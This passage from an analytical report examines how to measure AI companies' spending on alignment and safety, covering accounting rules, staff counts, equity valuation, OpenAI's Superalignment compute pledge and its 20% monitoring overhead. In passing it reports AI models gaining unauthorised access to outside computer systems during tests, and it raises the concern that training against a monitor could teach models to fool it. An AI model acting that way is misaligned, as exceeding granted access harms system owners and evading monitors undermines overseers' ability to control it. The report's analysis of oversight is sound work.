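| Alignment experiments, and audits of unreleased models | Research and development |
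| Filters and monitors that run on customers' requests | Cost of revenue |
| Monitoring of agents that work inside the company | Research and development |
| Policy staff and donations to outside researchers | General and administrative expenses |

A newer rule, Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, will require companies to show how much of each main expense line consisted of employee pay, depreciation, amortisation and purchases of inventory. This doesn't help much in measuring alignment spending, because it sorts costs by type rather than purpose. The rule applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so Anthropic's first figures under it should be those for 2027, published in early 2028. They will show the total cost of the company's research staff, which is an upper limit on alignment salaries. The rule has no category for rented cloud computing, so companies may include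 it in a remainder that they need only describe in words.

Companies might one day have to disclose a safety figure under the rules on segments, the parts of a business that a company reports on separately. Companies must disclose significant expenses that are regularly reported to the chief decision-maker as part of a segment's results, even if the whole company is one segment. If Anthropic's chief executive regularly received a safety budget in that form, and the amount was significant, the company might have to publish it. Anthropic could avoid this by not preparing the figure in that form.

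### What AI laws require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to addressing spending. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Signatories agree that their management will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and compute, to the people responsible for managing severe risks. The code doesn't define how much is appropriate or require signatories to publish the amounts.

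California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The law doesn't require developers to report how much they spend on safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties and doesn't require spending reports either. A company with a detailed framework and a very small alignment team could comply with both laws.

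Regulators can also ask for information privately, and the answers may never become public. The Indian Express reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand in October for information on topics including the safety and security of its products.

A useful disclosure wouldn't need to be long. The invented company, which spends $10 billion a year in total and $3 billion on compute for training and research, could write:

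> In the year to 31 December 2026 we spent $210 million on alignment research: $150 million on compute and $60 million on staff. This was 2.1% of our total costs, and the compute was 5% of our spending on compute for training and research. We count work to find out why our models depart from what people intend, to prevent it, and to test whether the methods work. We leave out dangerous-capability tests, filters and monitoring ($300 million of compute), security ($150 million), routine post-training ($400 million) and revenue lost through delays. We had spent all $210 million by the end of the year, and we exclude a further $50 million we have promised to outside researchers. We classified each project when we approved it. Our auditor checked the amounts against our accounts, but not the classification.

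This answers all five questions from the section on what alignment spending consists of. Readers who prefer a wider count can get most of it by adding back the excluded items.

The company would need to tag its computing jobs by project and set an internal price for an hour of chip time, because a shared pool of chips has no separate bill for each team. This would take some work, but Anthropic's estimate for July suggests that a lab can at least classify its compute by purpose. The bigger difficulty is that publishing a figure would tempt managers to relabel projects as alignment, and an auditor who checks only the amounts would not notice. A short list of the largest projects would help outsiders judge whether the labels are accurate.

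### Delays and shelved releases

Some safety measures burden a company without appearing in its accounts as an expense. The Indian Express reports, citing Anthropic's October filing, that the company suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models broke into outside systems. It also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. This may be the same delay as the postponement of pre-training to January 2027, which Anthropic attributed to both security and alignment, so adding the two together could count one delay twice. A delay purely to prevent theft would belong only in the wide count.

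OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Pauses like these may barely change the reported expenses. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's compute costs follow the capacity that suppliers make available, regardless of current demand. A chip that sits idle for six weeks costs the company about as much as one that trains a model. Shelving a model doesn't change its training expense, which isn't safety spending because the company trained the model to sell it. Even the direct cost of a single training run is hard to find. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the prospectus as saying only that runs may take weeks or months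 and cost many millions of dollars.

What the company loses is revenue, and an outsider can make a rough estimate of it in four steps:

1. Take the company's current weekly revenue.
2. Guess how much the new model would have added to it.
3. Multiply by the number of weeks by which the launch slips.
4. Subtract the costs that the extra sales would have brought.

Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $1.3 billion a week. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. For a launch that slips by six weeks, the results are:

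| Assumed addition to weekly revenue | Revenue forgone | After the costs of those sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $390 million | $260 million |
| 10% | $780 million | $520 million |
| 30% | $2.35 billion | $1.55 billion |

The result depends almost entirely on the second step. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive usage, but revenue changes after earlier releases don't isolate that effect, because the company often changes its prices at the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so higher usage afterwards would reflect the price as well as the model.

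The estimate could also be too low if customers move to a competitor during the delay and stay there, because the loss would continue long after the six weeks. It could be too high because a late start to training need not delay the launch by the same amount. Anthropic also says that customers want more compute than it can supply. During a pause, it could use some of the training chips to serve them, or buy less of the expensive short-term compute that pushed it into a loss in the third quarter. That would recover part of the forgone revenue, and a short delay might even raise profits for a while.

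Enforcement against misuse can also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. The company received this money, so it isn't yet a cost, but the figure gives an idea of how much revenue faster enforcement might have cost. Not all of it concerns safety, since it includes revenue from customers who broke commercial terms. It excludes revenue from rule-breakers Anthropic never caught.

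Companies should report forgone revenue separately from spending because it doesn't pay for research. Suppose the invented company, with its $210 million of alignment spending, delayed a launch and lost an estimated $520 million in revenue. If it added the two, its reported alignment spending would rise to $730 million even though it had done no more research. A larger company would also appear more committed than a smaller one that waited equally long, because it had more sales to lose. And a company that cared only about sales might also delay a model that failed its safety tests, because releasing it could drive customers away.

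A company that wants credit for a delay can describe it in a separate sentence: "We started training six weeks late to strengthen security and alignment, and estimate that this will reduce our revenue by between $390 million and $2.35 billion, depending on how much the new model would have added to sales." If chips stood idle during the delay, the company should give their cost separately and say that its operating expenses already include it.

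## Counting the people who work on safety

Company accounts don't list safety spending separately, so outsiders have tried counting safety staff instead. Companies also keep team sizes private, but many employees describe their jobs online, which lets outsiders make a rough count. Converting that count into spending takes several more assumptions.

### The Glass.ai count

Olson published a count of this kind on 18 March 2026. She had asked the companies for figures, and when they declined she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to the full column in Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3.4% of an estimated total of more than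 11,000 employees.

Olson gives a separate number only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373. The other three companies had 254 between them.

Anthropic's share is a rough estimate because the company was growing fast. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026. If it grew steadily between those dates, it had 3,000 to 4,000 employees in March 2026, so 119 people would be 3% to 4% of its staff. If Glass.ai's total includes a similar figure for Anthropic, the share at the other three companies was between 3.2% and 3.6%.

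The result is surprising for a company whose founders left OpenAI to build a more safety-focused laboratory. Either Anthropic's staffing differs less from its competitors' than its reputation suggests, or the method misses more people there than elsewhere. Anthropic favors the second explanation, and told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work mainly on making advanced AI less risky.

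OpenAI and Google DeepMind also objected that the estimates were too low. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI didn't respond. None of the three companies that objected gave its own number.

The objection is plausible, but it's hard to give it much weight when each company could have settled the matter by publishing one figure. Olson goes further and takes their silence as a hint that safety might not be the priority they claim. That inference is weak because, as she notes, AI companies are secretive about most things, including how they build their models and what data they use. They would probably not disclose the size of a safety team even if it were large.

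### Errors in both directions

Glass.ai deliberately counted broadly, including people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Each group could inflate the count. A fellow on a four-month contract does a third of a year's work but counts as one person. Many bug bounty participants are not employees, so the 373 may include people who are not among the 11,000.

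Generic job titles can lead to both overcounts and undercounts. A "member of technical staff" might study deception in models or make training runs faster. A search of public sources may still include someone who once wrote a safety paper but has since moved to other work, and it will probably miss someone who does alignment research but doesn't mention it in their profile.

Headcounts are inaccurate when people split their time. Ten researchers who each spend one day a week on alignment do the work of two full-time researchers, but a headcount will include either all ten or none. If Anthropic is right that safety is part of all its key teams, many of its staff may split their time this way. Counting full-time equivalents, which add up the fractions of people's time, would fix this, but only the company has the records to do that properly.

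The largest overcount comes from Glass.ai's definition, which covers people who align AI with human values, people who keep the systems secure, and people who stop chatbots from sending users "spiralling into psychosis". The first group belongs in the narrow count, which covers only alignment research. The last group mostly belongs in the middle count, which adds safety testing and safeguards. That group would include trust-and-safety staff, who handle abuse reports and account bans. Security staff belong only in the wide count. Treating all 373 people as alignment researchers therefore overstates the number by an unknown but probably large margin.

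Another way to count is to identify the people who wrote published research. This is better at finding alignment researchers, but it misses those whose work is unpublished and the engineers who build the researchers' tools. It is also hard to decide how to count authors who contribute to one safety paper and then return to their usual jobs.

373 is probably too low as a count of everyone whose job is to reduce risks from AI, and it may well be too high as a count of alignment researchers. The table shows how much the share changes under different corrections, with the total kept at 11,000.

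| Assumption | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| A third of those counted do alignment research | 124 | 1.1% |
| Half of those counted do alignment research | about 187 | 1.7% |
| Glass.ai's count as published | 373 | 3.4% |
| The true number is twice as high | 746 | 6.8% |
| The true number is three times as high | 1,119 | 10.2% |

Olson's basic claim, that safety staff are a small minority, holds up well. Even if Glass.ai missed two out of every three safety staff, about nine employees in ten would work on something else. The true share would reach 20% only if Glass.ai missed five out of six.

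The employees who don't work on safety include salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and the engineers who keep the products running, as well as people who make models more capable. If, for example, only 4,400 of the 11,000 employees did research and engineering on models, the 373 safety staff would equal 8.5% of that group. Olson compares investment in safety roles with the money that goes into making systems more powerful, and a share of all staff can't support that comparison.

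Safety's share of all staff can also fall for reasons unrelated to research. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles grew over the past year from 17% to 31% of job openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 work on safety, and it hires 500 salespeople. Safety's share of staff falls from 10% to 6.7%, although the company has as many safety and capabilities researchers as before.

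A small team may also achieve a lot. Olson points out that a core group of about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. She uses both examples as evidence that companies put few people on the humanitarian work they publicise, but they are equally good evidence that headcount is a poor measure of results.

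### Closed teams and departures

News about safety staff often concerns a team that a company has closed. OpenAI's Superalignment team, known for the computing power the company promised it in 2023, lasted less than a year, and both of its leaders left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) then reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Although that figure comes from one former insider, the departures are more useful evidence than the team's closure, because members of a closed team may carry on with the same research under another manager.

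In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team. Future Humanism, a commentary site, says OpenAI created the team in 2024 to ensure that humanity benefits from AGI. *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, an opinion piece on the site Intelligibberish, reports that OpenAI called the closure a "routine reorganization", but treats it as the end of a safety team. Both sites are openly critical of OpenAI, and neither is a strong source for the team's daily work.

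The closure did not increase any of the three counts, and it may not have reduced the narrow one either. The team had "alignment" in its name, but its stated purpose concerned OpenAI's mission and its effects on humanity, which is different work from finding out why a model misbehaves. Subtracting the team from a count of alignment researchers would require knowing how many of its members did such research and how many of those stopped.

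The same month, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led the Safeguards Research Team. In a farewell note quoted by Olson, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". His departure reduces the middle count by one, but a headcount is a poor measure of what the company lost because it counts the head of a research team the same as a new fellow.

### The reassignments of 2026

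Later in the year, companies instead moved existing staff onto protective work. In the summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

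The 150 engineers went to the security side of that diagnosis, so the move increases only the wide count. It adds fewer than 150 people to that count, because some of the work is on reliability and privacy. Reliability work keeps a service running, and a company that cared only about sales would pay for it. Privacy work protects users' data, which is worthwhile but does not obviously count as security.

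OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in 2026. This too would increase only the wide count, and the size of the increase is unclear without the total number of production engineers. Until OpenAI gives a number, an analyst should record the move but leave it out of the sum.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is harder to classify. Amodei made it in the same essay that announced the delay to the company's next model. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had reassigned "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving "over 100 more". Mathur also lists monitoring as a destination and reports that the second group includes some of the company's senior technical team leaders.

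If "dozens" means between 30 and 100, the two groups total roughly 130 to 200 people, or 2.5% to 4% of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September. That is more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at the company in March. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models, so it probably overlaps little with the 150 product engineers.

All of these people add to the wide count. Those who went to safeguards and monitoring also add to the middle count, and only those who went to alignment research add to all three. The announcement doesn't give the proportions, and most of the staff could easily be in security. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own.

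Even the alignment group may include people who don't do research in the narrow sense. Anthropic is improving its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, to make its models better aligned. Finding out which flaws in those environments teach a model to cheat is alignment research, but applying a known fix to thousands of environments is closer to routine product work, even if the fix benefits the next model more than the research does.

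The count also depends on whether the moves have happened and how long they last. On 30 November Anthropic was still moving the second group, so some of those 100 or more people had not yet changed jobs. Someone who spends six weeks on alignment and then returns to pre-training adds little more than a tenth of a year's work. An accurate annual figure would count each reassigned person as the fraction of the year they spent in the new job.

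### Turning people into money

The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the people into full-time equivalents for the year.
2. Multiply by the cash cost of each, which includes salary, bonus, benefits and a share of overheads such as offices.
3. Decide whether to include equity, meaning shares and options, and how to value it.
4. Add the compute that the researchers use.

Multiplying headcount by pay can greatly underestimate alignment spending because it leaves out compute. The invented company from the earlier sections spends $60 million a year on alignment staff. If each costs $500,000, there are 120 of them. The company also spends $150 million a year on compute for their experiments, or $1.25 million per person. An outsider who got both the headcount and the pay right would estimate $60 million and miss more than two thirds of the $210 million total.

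Applying the share of staff to the company's whole budget is no better. At $500,000 each, the company's $1.5 billion of staff costs would pay for 3,000 employees, so 120 people are 4% of staff. Four percent of its $10 billion budget is $400 million, almost double the true figure. This estimate is too high because half the budget goes on serving customers, which involves little work by alignment researchers. Similarly, Glass.ai's figure of 3.4% of staff doesn't mean that the companies spend 3.4% of their money on safety.

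Equity may be the largest part of a researcher's pay, and it is the hardest to value. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options had an "intrinsic value" of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026. This is the difference between what the shares were worth and the price employees would pay for them, which averaged $2.89 a share. Dividing this value by 5,300 employees gives about $18.5 million each, but that is a bad estimate of annual pay because the gain built up over several years, is unlikely to be spread evenly across the staff, and was not paid out in cash.

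A better starting point is the $23.7 billion of expense that Anthropic had yet to record for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees earn over time. The company expected to record this over an average of about 2.1 years, which comes to very roughly $11 billion a year, or $2.1 million per employee. Senior researchers probably receive much more than average and junior office staff much less, so this figure could be far off for a safety team.

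The timing of stock expense can also distort estimates of pay per employee. If Anthropic's share sale had taken place on 30 June, the company would have recorded $2.9 billion of expense for stock units at once, for work that employees had already done. It completed the sale in November, so a similar charge should appear in its fourth-quarter accounts. Dividing that quarter's staff costs by the number of employees would make pay appear to have jumped, even though much of the increase related to earlier periods.

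Using the market price of the shares would make the estimate even less stable. In April selected shareholders, including current and former employees, could sell at about $25.91 a share. The price in the November share sale was $83, and according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November after rising 15.9% that day. An estimate that valued researchers' shares at the latest price would have shown the company's spending on those shares rising 15.9% in a day, even though the research hadn't changed. Accounting rules generally avoid this by fixing the value of an award when the company grants it. The simplest approach for an outsider is to give one figure with equity and one without.

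Spending on compute varies even more from person to person. A researcher who studies in theory how a model might deceive its developers may need hardly any compute. One who trains several versions of a large model to see which become deceptive could use compute in a month that costs more than they earn in a year. The following table shows the effect of varying the three uncertain amounts together. The amounts are assumptions chosen to illustrate the range, except for the high figure for equity, which is the rough Anthropic average, and the middle figure for compute, which comes from the invented company.

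| Per full-time researcher, per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay and overheads | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1 million |
| Equity | $0 | $1 million | $2.1 million |
| Compute | $250,000 | $1.25 million | $5 million |
| Total | $650,000 | $2.85 million | $8.1 million |
| Total for 100 researchers | $65 million | $285 million | $810 million |

The high total is more than 12 times the low one for the same 100 people. Doubling or tripling Glass.ai's count would change the total less than that, so someone with limited time would do better to look for evidence on compute than to search LinkedIn for a few more safety researchers.

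The number of people is also becoming a worse guide to the amount of work, because AI systems now do so much of it. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code isn't the same as more progress, but WPXI reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI.

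A safety team with the same help could do much more research without hiring anyone, and most of the added cost would be compute. Anthropic also plans to experiment with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. Mathur reports that the company won't use the model for capabilities research during that period, but that security, alignment and safety staff may use it once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. A safety researcher could therefore have a more capable assistant than a colleague in pre-training for up to two weeks, even though a headcount would include each of them as one person.

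## Reading compute pledges and compute shares

Compute probably costs more than staff in most alignment research, so a company's compute figures are more useful to an outsider than its headcount. Companies release a few of these figures, nearly always as percentages, but it is hard to work out what each one is a percentage of. OpenAI has announced two figures of 20% since 2023. One was for research and the other is for monitoring, so neither helps in interpreting the other.

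### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and aimed to solve the problem in four years. Methods such as RLHF rely on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected people to lose that ability as models became smarter than them. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human researcher, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

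OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the pledge in two ways. Near the top, OpenAI dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the new team. Further down, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and says it expects many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, compute that other teams used on the same problem would also count, so the Superalignment team could have received well under 20% without OpenAI breaking its promise.

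OpenAI was clearer about what the compute was for, describing the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms. The pledge is therefore close to the narrow count, which covers only alignment research. Few later figures from any company are so specific about the type of work.

Some accounts of the pledge soon dropped the qualifier "to date". The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept its meaning, describing the pledge as 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post described the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips the company had not yet bought. Even Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left the qualifier out when he said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted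 in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### How much 20% could have been

The qualifier matters because AI companies add compute quickly. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute in the first year of a pledge, 3 in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth, or 40 units in total. (The yearly tripling keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of OpenAI's growth.) A 20% pledge could mean any of the following.

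| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 8 | 20% |
| A fifth of the compute already under contract for the first three years | 2.6 | 6.5% |
| A fifth of the first year's capacity, held for four years | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5% of the first year's capacity in each of four years | 0.2 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading gives 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The most natural reading of OpenAI's words is probably that safety gets a fifth of the first year's capacity for four years. On that reading, safety's share falls from 20% in the first year to 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth, even though the company keeps its promise throughout.

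These shares depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute only doubled each year, the total would be 15 units, and the same 0.8 units would be 5.3% of it. If compute didn't grow at all, the share would stay at 20%.

The reading with three years of contracts comes from the word "secured". A company can secure compute by signing contracts for data centres that don't exist yet, so it may have secured far more than it can use that day. OpenAI didn't say whether it was counting chips in operation or chips on order.

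The team itself apparently never got an answer to most of this. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there were no clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% for the first three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

### What the team received

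About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's share came out of that budget, as other teams' shares did. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute for new projects, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

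The New Yorker reported on the shortfall in April 2026, citing four people who worked on the team or closely with it. They said the team's resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

The real share could be smaller still if the team's chips are older than the rest of the company's. If a company has 100 old chips and 100 new ones that are four times as fast, a team with four old chips has 2% of the chips but only 0.8% of the computing capacity. The New Yorker's sources may have allowed for this, but it isn't clear from the quoted passage whether their 1–2% refers to chips, operations or money.

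OpenAI has said little in reply, and it didn't respond to Kahn. After Leike resigned and said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical approaches to future ones. The New Yorker notes that OpenAI disputes one claim, that it kept better hardware for work that made money, but this doesn't deny the 1–2% figure. According to the magazine, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

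Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and the two groups may overlap, so there may be fewer than ten separate witnesses. Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. But Leike complained under his own name, and nobody has published an account in which the team got the compute it expected.

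### Did OpenAI break the pledge?

Growth alone can't explain the gap. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it. The company's total compute would have had to grow tenfold in that time for a fifth of its July 2023 compute to become 2% of the total. Kahn's sources also made their comparison with the July 2023 compute, so later growth doesn't affect it.

The least generous reading of the pledge gives OpenAI a stronger defense. If the company's compute had tripled by May 2024, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one, slightly above the 5% a year that this reading requires, though 1% would equal only 3%. So OpenAI could have been roughly on schedule on this reading, but hardly anyone who read the announcement in 2023 would have expected so little.

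Delivering most of the compute late could also have made sense, because the plan was to build an automated researcher first and then give it huge amounts of compute. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the smaller requests, and if it had intended to deliver in the fourth year, it would presumably have kept the team going until then.

The second wording promised the compute to the problem, not to the team, and the four years run until July 2027. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research arm. OpenAI could argue that whatever compute those researchers and others have since used on the problem counts towards the 20%. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this without a record of compute by project.

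The New Yorker valued the pledged 20% of compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, and Kahn puts the team at about 25 people when it closed. That would have been $10 million of compute per person per year, twice the highest figure in the earlier estimate of what a safety researcher costs. On the same basis, 1–2% would have been $500,000 to $1 million per person per year, which is an ordinary budget for this kind of work. Murati may therefore have been right that the pledge was unrealistic, at least for the first year or two, although other teams were supposed to share the compute and OpenAI had chosen the number itself.

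The pledge was useful to OpenAI even though the team didn't get the compute. Leike told the New Yorker it was "a pretty effective retention tool". thezvi is angry about this because people made career decisions based on a promise that a senior executive later called unrealistic. The complaint is fair, and it is a reason to give a company no credit for a compute pledge until it reports using some of the compute.

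Pledges are also weak because they compete with everything else in the compute budget, and a public promise doesn't reserve any chips unless somebody enters it in that budget. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes OpenAI's researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that executives often refused researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. These researchers were not necessarily working on safety, so the refusals show only that executives decide how OpenAI allocates compute.

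### A pledge that outsiders could check

A company could avoid most of these problems with a few more sentences. The invented company from the earlier sections, which spends $3 billion a year on compute for training and research, might write:

> In each quarter of 2027, we will give alignment research at least 5% of the compute we use for training and research. We will measure this in chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of the chips. Monitoring, misuse filters and product training do not count toward the 5%. We will publish the share within 60 days of the end of each quarter and make up any shortfall in the next quarter.

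If the company's spending stayed level, this would come to $37.5 million of compute a quarter. The promise applies to the company's compute at the time, so the amount grows as that compute grows. The quarterly reports would show if the company was leaving everything until the end, and the adjustment for speed would prevent it from meeting the target with its slowest chips.

A fixed number of chip-hours would also work, and might be easier to verify because nobody would need to know the company's total compute. But it would shrink relative to the rest of the company, as the Superalignment pledge did on its most natural reading.

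### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

The second 20% figure dates from 18 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", so monitoring 100 units of inference takes about 20 more. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads, so 20% is only a rough average.

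The monitors cover only a limited part of OpenAI's work. The company requires them when a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. From 7 August it also required them whenever Astra used tools. These rules leave out pre-training, which may take a great deal of compute, and anything that older models do. Even in reinforcement learning, only part of the compute is inference. The model uses inference to produce attempts at a task, but the training algorithm also uses compute to adjust the weights based on the results.

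OpenAI hasn't published the share of its compute that the monitors cover. The table shows how much difference this share makes, starting from 100 units of compute without monitoring.

| Share of compute under monitoring | Compute added by monitoring | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 units | 2.0% |
| 25% | 5 units | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10 units | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20 units | 16.7% |

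If a quarter of OpenAI's compute is under monitoring, the monitors take about 4.8% of the total, which includes their own compute. Even if all of it were monitored, they would take 16.7%. thezvi thinks the monitoring applies to "most of what counts", but this is a judgement about risk, and the riskiest work could easily be a small fraction of the compute.

As the figure was repeated, what it was a percentage of was sometimes dropped or changed. Constantin correctly writes that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by what it covers, but the headline mentions only a "20% compute cost". thezvi quotes the academic Ethan Mollick describing a commitment of 20% of "research inference compute", which is broader than the part OpenAI monitors. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon jokingly replied to him, "superalignment achieved".

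The joke works because the two percentages match, but the compute is used for different purposes. The 2023 pledge was for research into an unsolved problem, whereas monitoring protects a particular training run or test while it is in progress.

Not all of the 20% is new. OpenAI already monitored its internal use of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement learning runs, and in August it extended and rebuilt that system. The increase is the 20% minus the old system's overhead, which OpenAI didn't publish. Constantin also reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring.

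The compute used for monitoring could rise quickly even if the overhead stays at 20%. Constantin reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) that OpenAI measured 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. If that ratio doubled and the monitors watched all the extra work, OpenAI would need about twice as much compute to monitor its agents.

The amount of compute also doesn't show whether a company uses its monitors well. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, asked what happens when the system catches a model misbehaving during training. If the company removes that attempt and continues training, it might gradually train models to fool the monitor, because only the misbehaviour the monitor misses would remain. The monitoring would use about the same amount of compute whether or not this made it less reliable. Micah Carroll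 replied that many details still needed ironing out and that they were trying to be careful about such concerns.

### The 5–10% OpenAI reportedly moved to safety

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that 5–10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety. If accurate, this figure is closer to what people want to know than the monitoring figure is, because it concerns a choice between safety and new capabilities. But its meaning depends so much on his exact wording that a second-hand report deserves little weight.

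The percentage could apply to all of OpenAI's compute or only to the compute it had been using to train new models. If a company had 100 units of compute and used 40 of them to train new models, 5–10% would be 5 to 10 units of its total compute but only 2 to 4 units of its training compute.

Chen's figure is also an increase, so it doesn't show how much compute safety had before or has now. If safety started with 3 units out of 100 and gained 5 to 10, it would now have 8 to 13. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July isn't directly comparable with Chen's 5–10%, because it is a level and probably a share of a different total.

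The biggest uncertainty is what "safety" includes. According to thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in August that OpenAI had moved a large amount of compute, some to alignment research and some to the new monitoring. If Chen was describing the same shift, monitoring could account for much of it. In the example with 100 units, monitoring a quarter of the work takes 5 units. If the company moved only 5 units, monitoring would use them all and alignment research would gain nothing. If it moved 10, up to 5 would be left for alignment research, though dangerous-capability tests might take some of those.

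How long the shift lasts also matters. If a company moves 8% of its compute for three months, that is 2% of a year's compute, assuming the total doesn't change. OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer, so part of the compute may have come from work that could not go ahead anyway. Using those chips for safety would still help, but it would disrupt the company's other work less than interrupting a run that was ready to continue.

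Chen has used a broad category before, telling The Irish Times in February 2026 that "long-term, foundational research" took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. He was rejecting claims by ten current and former employees that the company was moving resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. Both sides could be right if Chen's category includes research on the language models behind ChatGPT. Either way, the statement isn't about alignment, since long-term research can also aim to make models more capable, and Chen mentioned OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher in the same reply.

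### Misuse classifiers and falling overheads

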